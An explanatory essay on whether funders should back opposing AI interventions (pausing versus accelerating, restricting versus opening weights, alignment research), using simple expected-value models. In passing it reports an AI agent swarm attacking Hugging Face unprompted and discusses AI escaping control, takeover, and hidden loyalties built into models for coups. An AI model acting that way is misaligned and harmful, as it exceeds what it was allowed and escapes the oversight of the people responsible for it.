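# Funding opposing bets when it is unclear whether AI interventions help or harm

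## What does it mean to fund opposing bets when the sign is unknown?

Opposing bets are two or more funded projects where at least one undoes part of what another does, or is useful only if the other fails. Suppose a foundation has $10 million to spend on artificial intelligence (AI). Its trustees think the speed of AI development matters a great deal, but after months of reading they still cannot tell whether slowing it would help or harm. As a compromise, one trustee proposes giving $5 million to a campaign to slow development down and $5 million to a campaign to speed it up, so that the foundation will have backed whichever side turns out to be right.

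People who follow the subject closely also disagree. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for delaying superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every economically relevant field) until 2040. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had called for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supports it. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objects that a moratorium in one country alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game theory paper, reports both positions and finds that self-interest alone can justify a moratorium once the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the benefits of geopolitical supremacy.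 The trustees could easily find a campaign to fund on either side.

### Sign, size and expected value

An intervention is anything a funder can pay for to change how things turn out, such as a research grant, a lobbying campaign, or a fellowship. Its counterfactual effect is the difference between the world with the grant and the world without it. If a foundation gives $5 million to a campaign that another donor would have funded anyway, the grant adds almost nothing to the campaign, even if the campaign goes well. The grant's real effect is whatever the other donor does with the money it saved.

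Doing nothing scores zero on this way of counting. *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers), uses the same convention, which its author admits is a little awkward. Someone who judges acts purely by their consequences usually sees no basic difference between acting and doing nothing, so it is not obvious why doing nothing should be the benchmark. The choice still seems natural for a funder, because money a foundation does not spend is still available the next year.

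The sign of an intervention is whether its overall effect is good (positive) or bad (negative), regardless of size. Sign uncertainty means not knowing which. Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A grant with a 60 percent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 percent chance of doing 10 units of harm has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Doubt about the sign does not by itself make the expected value zero. A grant that is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 2 units of harm has an expected value of 4, and a funder who cares only about the average should want to make it.

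Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later joined the AI company Anthropic, discussed how close to even the odds are in practice in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. The host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that some work on security or on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) has about 60/40 odds of helping, judged 20 to 50 years later and assuming it makes any difference. Karnofsky broadly agreed for projects of small scope, but he put the odds at "worse than 51/49" for the whole long-run future, which is what draws many people to AI. Both men were giving impressions, not calculated estimates. Karnofsky does not think AI is unique in this respect. He said that handing out bed nets against malaria also comes out very close to 50/50 when judged by its effects on all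 future generations.

He did see one difference from global health that matters for opposing bets. Nearly everyone in global health wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, but people in AI hold rival theories of what would be good, and "there's some coalition that's trying to do the exact opposite" of whatever one attempts. Unlike a malaria funder with doubts about bed nets, an AI funder with doubts about slowing AI down can easily find a campaign for the opposite, and may come to see donating to it as prudent.

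### Three kinds of opposition

A portfolio is the set of interventions a funder pays for and the amount given to each. Its value depends on how the interventions combine, and two doubtful grants can combine in very different ways.

Direct opposites push the same variable in opposite directions. Campaigns for and against a moratorium on superintelligence are direct opposites, since every legislative vote one wins is a vote the other loses. The effects of direct opposites usually net out, meaning they cancel and leave little or nothing of either.

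In a pair with offsetting side effects, one intervention repairs harm that the other does to a different goal. In an AI policy dilemma Wiblin describes, concentrating AI development in a few tightly controlled projects may make an AI less likely to escape human control, but it may also help a small group seize power. A funder might therefore pay for central oversight and also for courts and auditors able to restrain the overseers. If this works, it removes the side effect and keeps the gain in control. If the funder instead paid for a second campaign to spread AI development across as many companies as possible, the two interventions would be direct opposites.

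Bets on different states of the world do not undo each other. Alignment research is useful if researchers can make advanced AI safe in the time they have, and preparations for a long international halt are useful if they cannot. One of the two grants will probably turn out to have been unnecessary, which is a cost, but it will not make the other grant less useful.

One way to tell the three kinds apart is to ask what the second grant does if the first was the right one to make. A direct opposite removes the first grant's benefit. A repair of side effects leaves the main benefit intact. A bet on a different state of the world does nothing except use money that could have gone to the first grant. Much disagreement about "funding both sides" comes from confusing the three. Critics who call the practice absurd are thinking of two rival campaigns, while defenders who call it common sense are thinking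 of alignment research and preparations for a halt, and both may be right about the pair they have in mind.

In practice, grants that a funder chose as bets on different states can become, in part, direct opposites. Karnofsky remarks that policy will respond to how tractable alignment research looks. If promising results persuade legislators that a halt is unnecessary, the alignment grant works against the halt grant.

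### A simple model of the pace case

The trustees' compromise is a case of direct opposites, and a small model captures it. Let the variable be the pace of AI development, with "up" meaning faster. Money on intervention A, the campaign for speed, moves the pace up. Money on intervention B, the campaign for slowing, moves it down by as much per dollar. If the foundation spends *a* dollars on A and *b* dollars on B, and each dollar moves the pace by *k*, then

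net change in pace = *k*(*a* − *b*).

Nobody knows whether up is good. Let *p* be the probability that it is. Suppose that one extra unit of pace is worth +*v* if up is good and −*v* if up is bad. The expected value of that unit is *pv* − (1 − *p*)*v*, or (2*p* − 1)*v*, and for the whole portfolio

expected value = *k*(*a* − *b*)(2*p* − 1)*v*.

An extra unit of pace has an expected value of 0.2*v* at *p* = 0.6, zero at *p* = 0.5, and −0.2*v* at *p* = 0.4. For the other factor, suppose $1 million moves the arrival of superintelligence by one day in either direction. Giving $10 million to A then brings the date forward by ten days, and giving $7 million to A and $3 million to B brings it forward by four. The trustee's even split also spends $10 million but leaves the date unchanged, whatever the value of *p*.

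Whether an AI intervention helps or harms depends partly on values, and a change in whose lives count can be enough to reverse the sign. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of people now alive. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that medicine guided by superintelligence could raise this to about 1,400 years by holding everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence at once has a chance *x* of killing everybody, launching still gives more expected years of life than never launching whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. When he lets safety work reduce the risk over time, some delay is often worthwhile, but typically less than ten years, and he warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. Haggstrom,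 in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for acceleration, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom doesn't present the analysis as final, and notes that his 2003 work, which took future generations into account, found that even very long delays can in theory be best if they lower existential risk (the risk of extinction or of some comparable permanent loss).

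The rest of the answer depends on a fact that nobody has measured. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates two sources of danger. State hazard is the monthly risk from having a model of a given capability in the world, and step hazard is the risk from each advance to a stronger model. Slower development spreads the same advances over more months, so it adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. A hazard of 1 percent a month gives about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe over a year. The extra time lowers the total danger only if safety researchers use it to reduce the risk from present and later models by more than the waiting adds.

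In Gan's numerical scenario, development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If the lab first puts all its computing power into safety research, then resumes development with a reduced share, the chance falls to 8 percent, even at the lowest research productivity at which Gan's construction can keep within limits on both monthly risk and delay. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements, and the benefit comes from what the lab does with the delay. A campaign that won a pause in which nobody did safety work would add months of state hazard and achieve little else. The trustees' *p* therefore has to account for what kind of slowing their money would bring about, as well as how productive safety research is and whose interests count.

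The model leaves a lot out. It assumes that the two campaigns are equally effective per dollar, which would be a coincidence. It treats each unit of pace as worth the same, whereas in many of Bostrom's cases the best delay is neither zero nor endless. This matters little for $10 million, which could change the pace only slightly. The model also assumes that an extra unit of pace would do as much harm if faster is worse as it would do good if faster is better. If the harm would be four times as large as the good, paying for speed would make sense only if *p* were above 0.8, rather than 0.5. The model ignores the campaigns' side effects and anything people might learn from them. It also uses a single number for *p*, though a funder may be unable to justify any particular one.

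### Why a financial hedge is an imperfect guide

The trustee who proposed the even split would probably call it a hedge, which is considered a sensible strategy in finance. An investor who owns shares with an expected return of 6 percent a year might spend 1 percent a year on options that pay out when the market crashes. The investor then earns 5 percent a year on average and takes less risk. This works because the shares have a positive expected return to begin with.

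A charitable bet of unknown sign may have no expected return. At *p* = 0.5, the campaign for speed and the campaign for slowing each have an expected value of zero, so funding both protects no expected gain. The risk also arises differently. An exporter who will receive a payment in euros next spring already stands to lose if the euro falls, and selling the euros in advance removes that risk. The trustees face no comparable risk from their own grants until they make the first one. If they fear that a campaign for slowing will do harm, they can avoid that risk and keep their $10 million by declining to fund it. An investor who buys a share and also bets against it gets the stake back, less fees, but the trustees can't recover money that campaigners have spent.

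Investors can also see how their bets are doing, because prices move daily and losses show up in their accounts. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (Brinkman et al., 2026) points out that AI safety projects have no clear market signal, so a project can have users, citations and funding while making matters worse. A foundation that backed both campaigns might never learn which one it should have dropped.

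The comparison works better when each grant has positive expected value. Wiblin suggested to Karnofsky that doubling every kind of AI safety work at once would surely be more than 51 percent likely to help, and Karnofsky agreed, since a larger sample has less noise. The arithmetic supports them under generous assumptions. If 10,000 projects of equal size each have a 51 percent chance of doing one unit of good and a 49 percent chance of doing one unit of harm, and if they succeed or fail independently, the chance that they do good on balance is about 98 percent. If the odds are exactly 50/50, the total never has a better-than-even chance of being good, however many projects there are. If the projects come in directly opposed pairs, each pair adds up to zero, and so does the total.

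The case for any set of opposing bets therefore depends on its residual gain, which is the benefit, if any, that remains after the bets' effects cancel out, and on whether the funder could have bought that benefit for less. The trustees might hope, for instance, that two well-funded campaigns would leave legislators better informed about AI, even if the votes came out as they would have anyway. They would then need to find out what it costs to inform legislators directly, which is probably less than $10 million.

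## Which AI interventions could do harm instead of good, and which pull against each other?

Most pairs of opposing bets a foundation might consider come from debates over how fast AI should advance, who should control the strongest models, and whether alignment research makes the future safer. In each debate, much of the disagreement about whether an intervention helps or harms depends on facts that someone could in principle find out.

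### Slowing down or backing a careful leader

The first debate is about how fast frontier models, the most capable ones, improve. A campaign for a pause slows them down, while support for a safety-minded developer, or for one country's lead over another, tends to speed them up. The people who give that support want the most careful company or the least dangerous government to lead, and seldom want speed for its own sake.

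The best-known recent argument for slowing AI is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He gives two reasons. The first is that AI systems increasingly help to build their own successors (recursive self-improvement), which has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. The second is that a swarm of agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that same summer without being asked to. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, though that timeline is his guess.

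Like Gan, Amodei values slowing AI development for the safety research it allows. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. Current models are worth studying, so he believes even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

Whether a slowdown helps safety research depends heavily on its date. Suppose a slowdown gives researchers 12 extra months now but takes away 6 months later, because chips and ideas pile up in the meantime and developers catch up quickly once it ends. If a later month of safety research is worth *w* times as much as a month now, the net gain is equivalent to 12 − 6*w* present months, which is positive if *w* is below 2 and negative if it is above. A high *w* was plausible in 2023, but Amodei in effect claims that the valuable months have now arrived,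 which would make *w* lower.

People who worry about the pile-up call it a hardware overhang. If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book on AI extinction risk, calls this "a pretty bad argument" for racing ahead (*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*). People also disagree about whether researchers need stronger models to make any progress, and neither side has an experiment to support its view. A reply to the LessWrong post *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* argues that very little effort has gone into theoretical alignment work so far, and that developers could end a fruitless pause and proceed slowly. Amodei's comparison of the 2023 models to bacteria, from which one could learn nothing about human psychology, suggests that researchers do need stronger models.

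A slowdown may do harm if it lets a less careful rival take the lead, prolongs other dangers that advanced AI might have reduced, or gives great power to whoever enforces it. Public debate is mostly about the first of these, and in practice the rival is China. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, counts restraint as only one of three "security factors", alongside progress in safety and the ability to evaluate risk.

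ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The true gap may be a couple of months longer, since American companies often keep their best models in-house for a while. The top American labs have roughly 16 times as much computing power, which by past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The think tank IFP estimates that Chinese labs make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese labs therefore depend on American labs, and slow down to some extent when American labs do.

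Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous computing power, so a rough estimate can treat the lead as proportional to the number of doublings that separate the two sides. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, or about 3.25 months of lead per doubling. If American labs gave up half their computing power, the lead from computing would fall from 13 months to 9.75. If distillation still let the follower recover half of that lead, the actual lead would fall from 6.5 months to about 4.9. For a funder who wants to extend the lead, doubling American computing power would add 3.25 months to the lead from computing but only about 1.6 to the actual lead, because the follower would gain too through distillation.

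The calculation could fail if recursive self-improvement lets a small advantage grow by itself. ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion: limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. If American companies instead delayed the release of finished models, Chinese labs would have less to copy and the gap might widen. Observer's opinion piece *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) favors delaying release and compares it to how regulators test new drugs. But a delay does not slow the growth of capabilities inside the labs, so it does little about the danger that worries Amodei most.

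Some writers doubt that a lead is worth protecting. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the contest with China is not a race and is not worth running. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. A lead could also make a country less safe. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) warn that rivals may be more likely to take extreme preventive action if they see American AI as a severe enough threat. Their argument is theoretical and drawn from international relations, but it applies to a grant for widening the lead whether or not the lead would bring dominance.

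Supporting a safety-minded developer can also do harm, as Amodei partly concedes. His strategy for Anthropic is a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts good practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that this works best for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic spurs others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even the best practices on offer are woefully inadequate.

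An older version of this objection tells people worried about AI to leave the companies altogether. The post *I Would Have Solved Alignment* collects examples, including Nate Soares' plea for researchers to stop advancing capabilities, work he considers highly anti-social. The usual reply is that if everyone who took the danger seriously had stayed out, other people would still have built large models, and their leaders might now be assuring legislators that there was nothing to worry about. Whether supporting a careful company helps or harms depends on how much the company speeds up the field compared with how much it improves its rivals' conduct. Amodei offers anecdotes about recruitment as evidence that rivals' conduct improves, but nobody has published a convincing estimate of either effect.

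### Who wants what on pace

Many people inside the industry now support some kind of slowing. In July 2026, by Willison's count, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), it says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop them. Zvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories did not ask for a slowdown now. A grant to develop such tools would therefore have little effect on the pace of AI progress unless somebody later decided to use them. The letter is good evidence of what many insiders fear, but much weaker evidence that slowing would help.

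The two governments that matter most, those of the US and China, have rejected the proposal in Amodei's September essay. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump responded by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", while Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that no single lab could risk slowing down alone. In November Anthropic did so modestly, delaying pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment first. It also barred the use of each new frontier model in research on later models for 14 days, except for safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and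 18 November. One company's restraint may therefore affect who is ahead more than how fast the field moves.

In the same essay, Amodei called for legislation, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. He still regards a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI's leaders responded within hours. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), they proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

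Critics who want stronger measures think a mild slowdown could itself do harm. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) cites several of them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until there are federal rules. Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, says nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, fear that case-by-case approval of models would let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". If these critics are right, a foundation that funds campaigns for both a ban and a lighter pacing law may find that the two work against each other, even though they are on the same side of the debate, because the lighter law reduces pressure for the ban.

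Many safety rules have almost no effect on how fast AI develops. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the cost of testing a future model for dangerous abilities at about $25 million, roughly a thousandth of the $25 billion or more it would take to train it. The author's contacts in the labs said that complexity and staff matter more than money. Even so, a funder can support testing requirements without taking much of a position on whether AI should develop faster.

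### Restricting powerful models or spreading them

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has a copy of them can run the model and retrain it, and a model whose weights are published is called "open-weight". The interventions in this debate change how many people can use the most capable systems without anyone else's permission. Closed weights, licences for developers and central oversight all reduce that number, while open weights and money for smaller developers increase it.

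Restriction helps by keeping dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them. A company can monitor a closed model, refuse a customer, or switch the model off. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two of its strongest models for several weeks earlier in 2026 to comply with American export controls. Nobody can suspend a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, and a user with the weights can train its safeguards away. Willison quotes Anthropic's fear of such models being "misused to carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks", though the company says it has never advocated a ban on open weights.

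Restricting access to AI does harm if the people who keep access use it to take power. Someone who wants to seize a country has always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and other workers, and many coups have failed because those people refused. AI systems that can do the same jobs would remove this check. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could deploy systems that are loyal to them personally, someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that others then rely on, or a small group could have exclusive access to abilities that make a coup easier, such as planning and cyberattack. Closed weights and a single central project make exclusive access more likely. No one has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument rests on reasoning about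 what future systems could do.

Several critics of the pacing proposals make a milder version of this point. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains in the Freedom Bunker report that Amodei says nothing about how to align the officials who would hold the kill switch. Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should police itself at all when the company proposing the rules is also winning the commercial race. Amodei is aware of the general problem. Quartz reads an essay he published in January as a warning about concentrated capability, in which power grows faster than the institutions meant to contain it.

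Rules can also concentrate the market even when nobody is trying to seize power. David Sacks, who co-chairs the American president's council of science advisers, says that Anthropic has lobbied for a law that would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, frontier models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. Sacks argues that a start-up that adapted an open-weight model of the smaller size would presumably have to comply with all the rules. Sacks opposes Anthropic's policies, but the threshold does matter, because lowering it from 10²⁷ to 10²⁵ could extend a licence requirement from a few giant companies to many of their smaller competitors. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, places Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, opposite Amodei on both open source and China.

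Whether restricting access to AI helps or harms depends on a comparison between two small probabilities, neither of which anyone knows to within a factor of five. Suppose, for illustration, that wide access adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe through misuse, and that tight control adds 0.2 points to the chance of a lasting seizure of power. Restriction is then better unless the seizure would be more than five times as bad as the catastrophe. A funder who thinks a permanent dictatorship would ruin the whole future may well believe it would be, while one who cares mainly about people now alive may not.

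The lag between closed and open models affects both sides of this comparison. Epoch AI's seven-month figure compares countries, not licences, but it roughly indicates the lag because many of China's strongest models have open weights. If an ability reaches open models seven months after closed ones, defenders have that time to patch software and prepare for attacks, but the people who control the closed models also have sole use of the ability until then. A campaign that lengthens the lag therefore increases both the benefit of restriction and its danger, while a shorter lag reduces both.

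A lead can stay the same in months while the gap in capability grows. If capability doubled every four months, a seven-month lead would mean an advantage of about 3.4 times. If recursive self-improvement cut the doubling time to one month, the advantage would be 128 times. The lag in months is therefore a poor guide to the risk of a coup during very fast progress, when that risk would be greatest.

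Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights, by training on its outputs. ChinaTalk reports that the Chinese company Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models in one campaign. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that the amount of data harvested has fallen by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find workarounds. When a model writes software, its actions remain visible, and rivals can train on them. A funder of restrictions on releasing weights should therefore expect them to limit who has dangerous abilities less than the legal change suggests.

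### Alignment research

Alignment research makes AI systems more reliable. If a system with goals of its own could escape control, greater reliability would lower the chance of an AI takeover. The attack on Hugging Face gives this concern some support, since the agents pursued targets that nobody had set them. People who doubt that alignment research does more good than harm mostly accept this, but they think its other effects could outweigh the benefit.

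Safety research can speed up AI development, because a company can sell a reliable system sooner and to more customers than an erratic one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began largely as alignment research and became a standard way to make chatbots useful enough to sell. The link is more direct in Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, so any research that satisfies it sooner will bring the training forward.

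Whether earlier training is harmful depends on how good the company's judgement is. If Anthropic's safety standard is sound, training earlier means that the danger has fallen, and the time saved is a benefit. If the standard is too low, better research on visible faults may help a company meet it while deeper faults remain. Zvi remarks that Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely, but does not explain how he would know. Safety research can also slow down other work by taking people away from it. According to UA.News, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 others.

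Methods that make AI systems obey their operators can also help a bad operator gain power. According to Forethought's account of coups, would-be dictators today lack the large, dependable workforce that AI could provide. People who see AI takeover as the main danger will want more obedient systems, while those more worried about human takeover may prefer systems that sometimes refuse. These concerns are partly compatible, because researchers can try to build systems that accept correction but refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. It is not known whether a system would keep doing both under pressure from its own developer.

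The most speculative worry is that research that brings an AI's goals close to human values, without getting them quite right, could be worse than no research because it could lead to extreme suffering. The argument is that an AI with goals entirely unrelated to ours might kill everyone, but would have little reason to create minds that suffer. An AI trained to care about almost everything humans care about would have detailed concepts of pleasure and pain. If a small error reversed or distorted its goals, the result could be far worse than extinction. A rival AI might also threaten to cause suffering to extract concessions from an AI that cared about preventing it.

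An error of this type has happened on a small scale. In 2019, OpenAI researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings when a bug reversed the sign of the reward. The model learned to produce the sexually explicit text that raters had been told to mark lowest. The researchers noticed and fixed the bug. The incident shows that a sign error can get into real training code, but it isn't evidence of how likely one would be to survive in a powerful system.

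The argument needs an estimate of how often research would produce a near miss. Suppose a research programme moves 10 percentage points of probability away from extinction, 9 to a good future and 1 to a future of extreme suffering. If extinction counts as zero, the programme has positive expected value as long as the bad future is less than nine times as bad as the good one is good. People who give special weight to suffering could reject it, and most others would accept it. But I invented the 9-to-1 split, and I know of no measurement that could replace it.

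Defenders of alignment research reply that much of it carries no such risk. For example, a researcher might work out what would happen if a cosmic ray flipped one bit in a computer's memory, or write a procedure to catch a reversed reward before a model is used. Such work helps on some views about the future and seems harmless on every plausible one. Safety researchers also study whether anyone should try to give an AI the full range of human values, and they could recommend against it. Some researchers aim to build systems that carry out limited tasks, which would avoid part of the problem.

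Sceptics think only a few projects are harmless. Even a good publication about one danger may draw attention away from another, and readers with different values may use it in ways its author would regret. Defenders answer that a vague possibility of harm should count for less than a clear and specific benefit. The two sides therefore disagree about what share of current projects carries a specific danger, and a funder can make progress by examining projects one at a time. Proposals for governing AI probably carry such dangers more often than technical work does, because they shift power between people who want different things.

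### How much of each pair cancels

The table sorts the main pairs of interventions into direct opposites, offsetting side effects, and bets on different states of the world. The last column is a judgement, since nobody has measured how much the interventions in each pair cancel each other out.

| Pair | Kind of opposition | How much cancels |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign for a pause and a campaign against any limit on pace | Direct opposites | Nearly all |
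| A campaign for a pause and support for a safety-minded developer | Direct opposites on pace only | The effect on pace, but not the developer's influence on safety practices |
| A slower American frontier and tighter controls on chip exports to China | Offsetting side effects | Little of the gain in safety, but some of the prospect of an agreement with China |
| A campaign for open weights and a campaign to restrict them | Direct opposites | Nearly all, for models of the same capability |
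| Central oversight and independent checks on the overseers | Offsetting side effects | Little, if the checks have real access |
| Alignment research and safeguards against coups | Offsetting side effects | Little |
| Alignment research and work to prevent near misses | Offsetting side effects | Little |
| Alignment research and preparations for a long halt | Bets on different states | Little, unless good results weaken support for a halt |

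The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to slow frontier AI development while restricting chip exports and protecting models from theft, so that China cannot overtake. The export controls counter that side effect of slowing down without reducing the extra time for safety research. But they also give Beijing a reason to see the whole plan as an attempt to hold China back, as its response shows, and this makes his third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, harder.

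Checks on central oversight can also fall short because outside evaluators have too little access. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give them access like an employee's, but Zvi says the companies have not yet gone that far, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who cannot see how a model was trained is unlikely to find a hidden loyalty in it. A funder who pays for both central control and weak checks on it therefore helps concentrate power while doing little to offset the harm.

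How much a grant to a pause campaign offsets a grant to a careful AI developer depends on what the developer's grant pays for. If it helps the developer train larger models, an equally effective grant to the pause campaign cancels its effect on the pace of AI development, leaving only whatever the developer's example does for safety elsewhere. If it pays for outside evaluators at the company, it hardly affects the pace, so the pause grant has very little to cancel.

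## Why can paying for both sides be worse than doing nothing?

A foundation that splits $10 million between two opposed campaigns gives up whatever good the money could have done elsewhere. The loss may be larger than that, because campaigns are unpredictable and seldom cancel each other out exactly.

### The netting argument

The simple model of the pace case needs one more term. If each $1 million moves the pace by one unit, worth one unit of good or harm, the campaigns for speed (A) and for slowing (B) together have an expected value of (2*p* − 1)(*a* − *b*), with *a* and *b* in millions of dollars and *p* still the chance that speed helps. But the foundation could have spent the money on something else. If its best alternative, say fellowships for security researchers, does *c* units of good per $1 million, then

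net expected value = (2*p* − 1)(*a* − *b*) − *c*(*a* + *b*).

The table uses *p* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.1. All these numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The 0.1 already allows for the chance that the fellowships do harm.

| Use of the $10 million | Expected value | Compared with the fellowships |
|---|---|---|
| All on A | 2 | +1 |
| $7 million on A, $3 million on B | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| $5 million on each | 0 | −1 |
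| Fellowships | 1 | 0 |

The 7–3 split does less good than the fellowships, even though it looks like a cautious way to back A. Each $1 million spent on fellowships would add 0.1 units. The same money adds 0.2 units if spent on A, a net gain of 0.1, but takes away 0.2 if spent on B, a net loss of 0.3. The trustees would have to put $7.5 million on A to match the fellowships.

No value of *p* makes a mix the best choice. The net value of $1 million is (2*p* − 1) − *c* on A and −(2*p* − 1) − *c* on B. These add up to −2*c*, so at least one of the two campaigns always loses value. With *c* at 0.1, A is worth funding if *p* is above 0.55, B if *p* is below 0.45, and neither in between. Trustees who cannot tell whether speed helps are probably in that middle range, where an even split is also most tempting.

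Some currency traders once made the same mistake with their own money. The National Futures Association's *Forex Price Adjustments and Trade Practices* (2008), a letter from an American self-regulatory body to the federal regulator, describes a strategy that dealers called "hedging", in which a customer bet in the same account that a currency would rise against another and that it would fall. Ten of the 17 dealers surveyed offered the strategy, and six promoted it on their websites, though many dealers admitted that it brought customers no financial benefit. It essentially removed any chance of profit while doubling the cost of trading. The customer also paid more interest on one position than the other earned, so the loss grew every day.

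The association proposed a ban. The current federal rule (eCFR, *Application and closing out of offsetting long and short positions*) requires a dealer to immediately offset a retail customer's new currency trade against any opposite trade the customer already holds.

Some dealers had defended the practice by arguing that a customer might have one strategy for the short term and another for the long term. A foundation could similarly want slower AI development now, while safety research catches up, and faster development afterwards. That would justify paying to slow development now and saving the rest of the money for later, but not paying for both campaigns in the same year.

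### Paying for noise

The two currency bets cancel exactly because both depend on the same exchange rate. But opposing campaigns have different staff, allies and luck, so one may succeed while the other fails.

Suppose $5 million gives each campaign an independent one-in-two chance of moving the arrival of superintelligence by ten days in its preferred direction. Each campaign then moves the date five days on average, or one day per $1 million, as in the first version of the trustees' example. Both campaigns fail a quarter of the time and both succeed a quarter of the time, so the date doesn't change half the time. It moves ten days earlier a quarter of the time and ten days later a quarter of the time. The average change is zero, but the trustees have paid for a 50 percent chance of moving a date they think matters a great deal in a random direction.

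The second grant makes harm more likely. If the trustees gave $5 million to the campaign for speed and kept the rest, then at *p* = 0.6 they would have a 30 percent chance of doing good (0.5 × 0.6) and a 20 percent chance of doing harm (0.5 × 0.4). If they then gave the other $5 million to the campaign for slowing, both chances would become 25 percent, which raises the chance of harm by 5 percentage points and reduces the expected gain to zero. Putting all $10 million into two independent efforts for speed would raise the chance of harm to 30 percent, but would also give a 45 percent chance of doing good. Trustees who mainly want to avoid doing harm would do better to give less to either side.

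How much randomness the grants add depends on how the two campaigns' chances of success are related. If both succeed when legislators are paying attention to AI and both fail when they aren't, their effects always cancel. If they are fighting over a single vote, one wins exactly when the other loses. If that vote would have happened anyway, equal funding may leave the odds unchanged, and the foundation has only wasted its money. But if the vote happens only because of the grants, the foundation has paid for a decision that could go either way.

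Noise does more harm when the current pace is already about right, because moving the date in either direction is then a mistake. Suppose a ten-day move either way does 2 units of harm. Since the even split moves the date half the time, it does 1 unit of harm on average, and the 1 unit of good the fellowships would have done is also lost.

### Landsburg's case for one charity

Many people split their donations even when the charities are not opposed. The economist Steven Landsburg argued in *Giving your all* (Slate, 1997) that most of them shouldn't. If a donor cares only about the people a charity helps, and gives little compared with the charity's size, the whole donation should go to the charity the donor thinks best.

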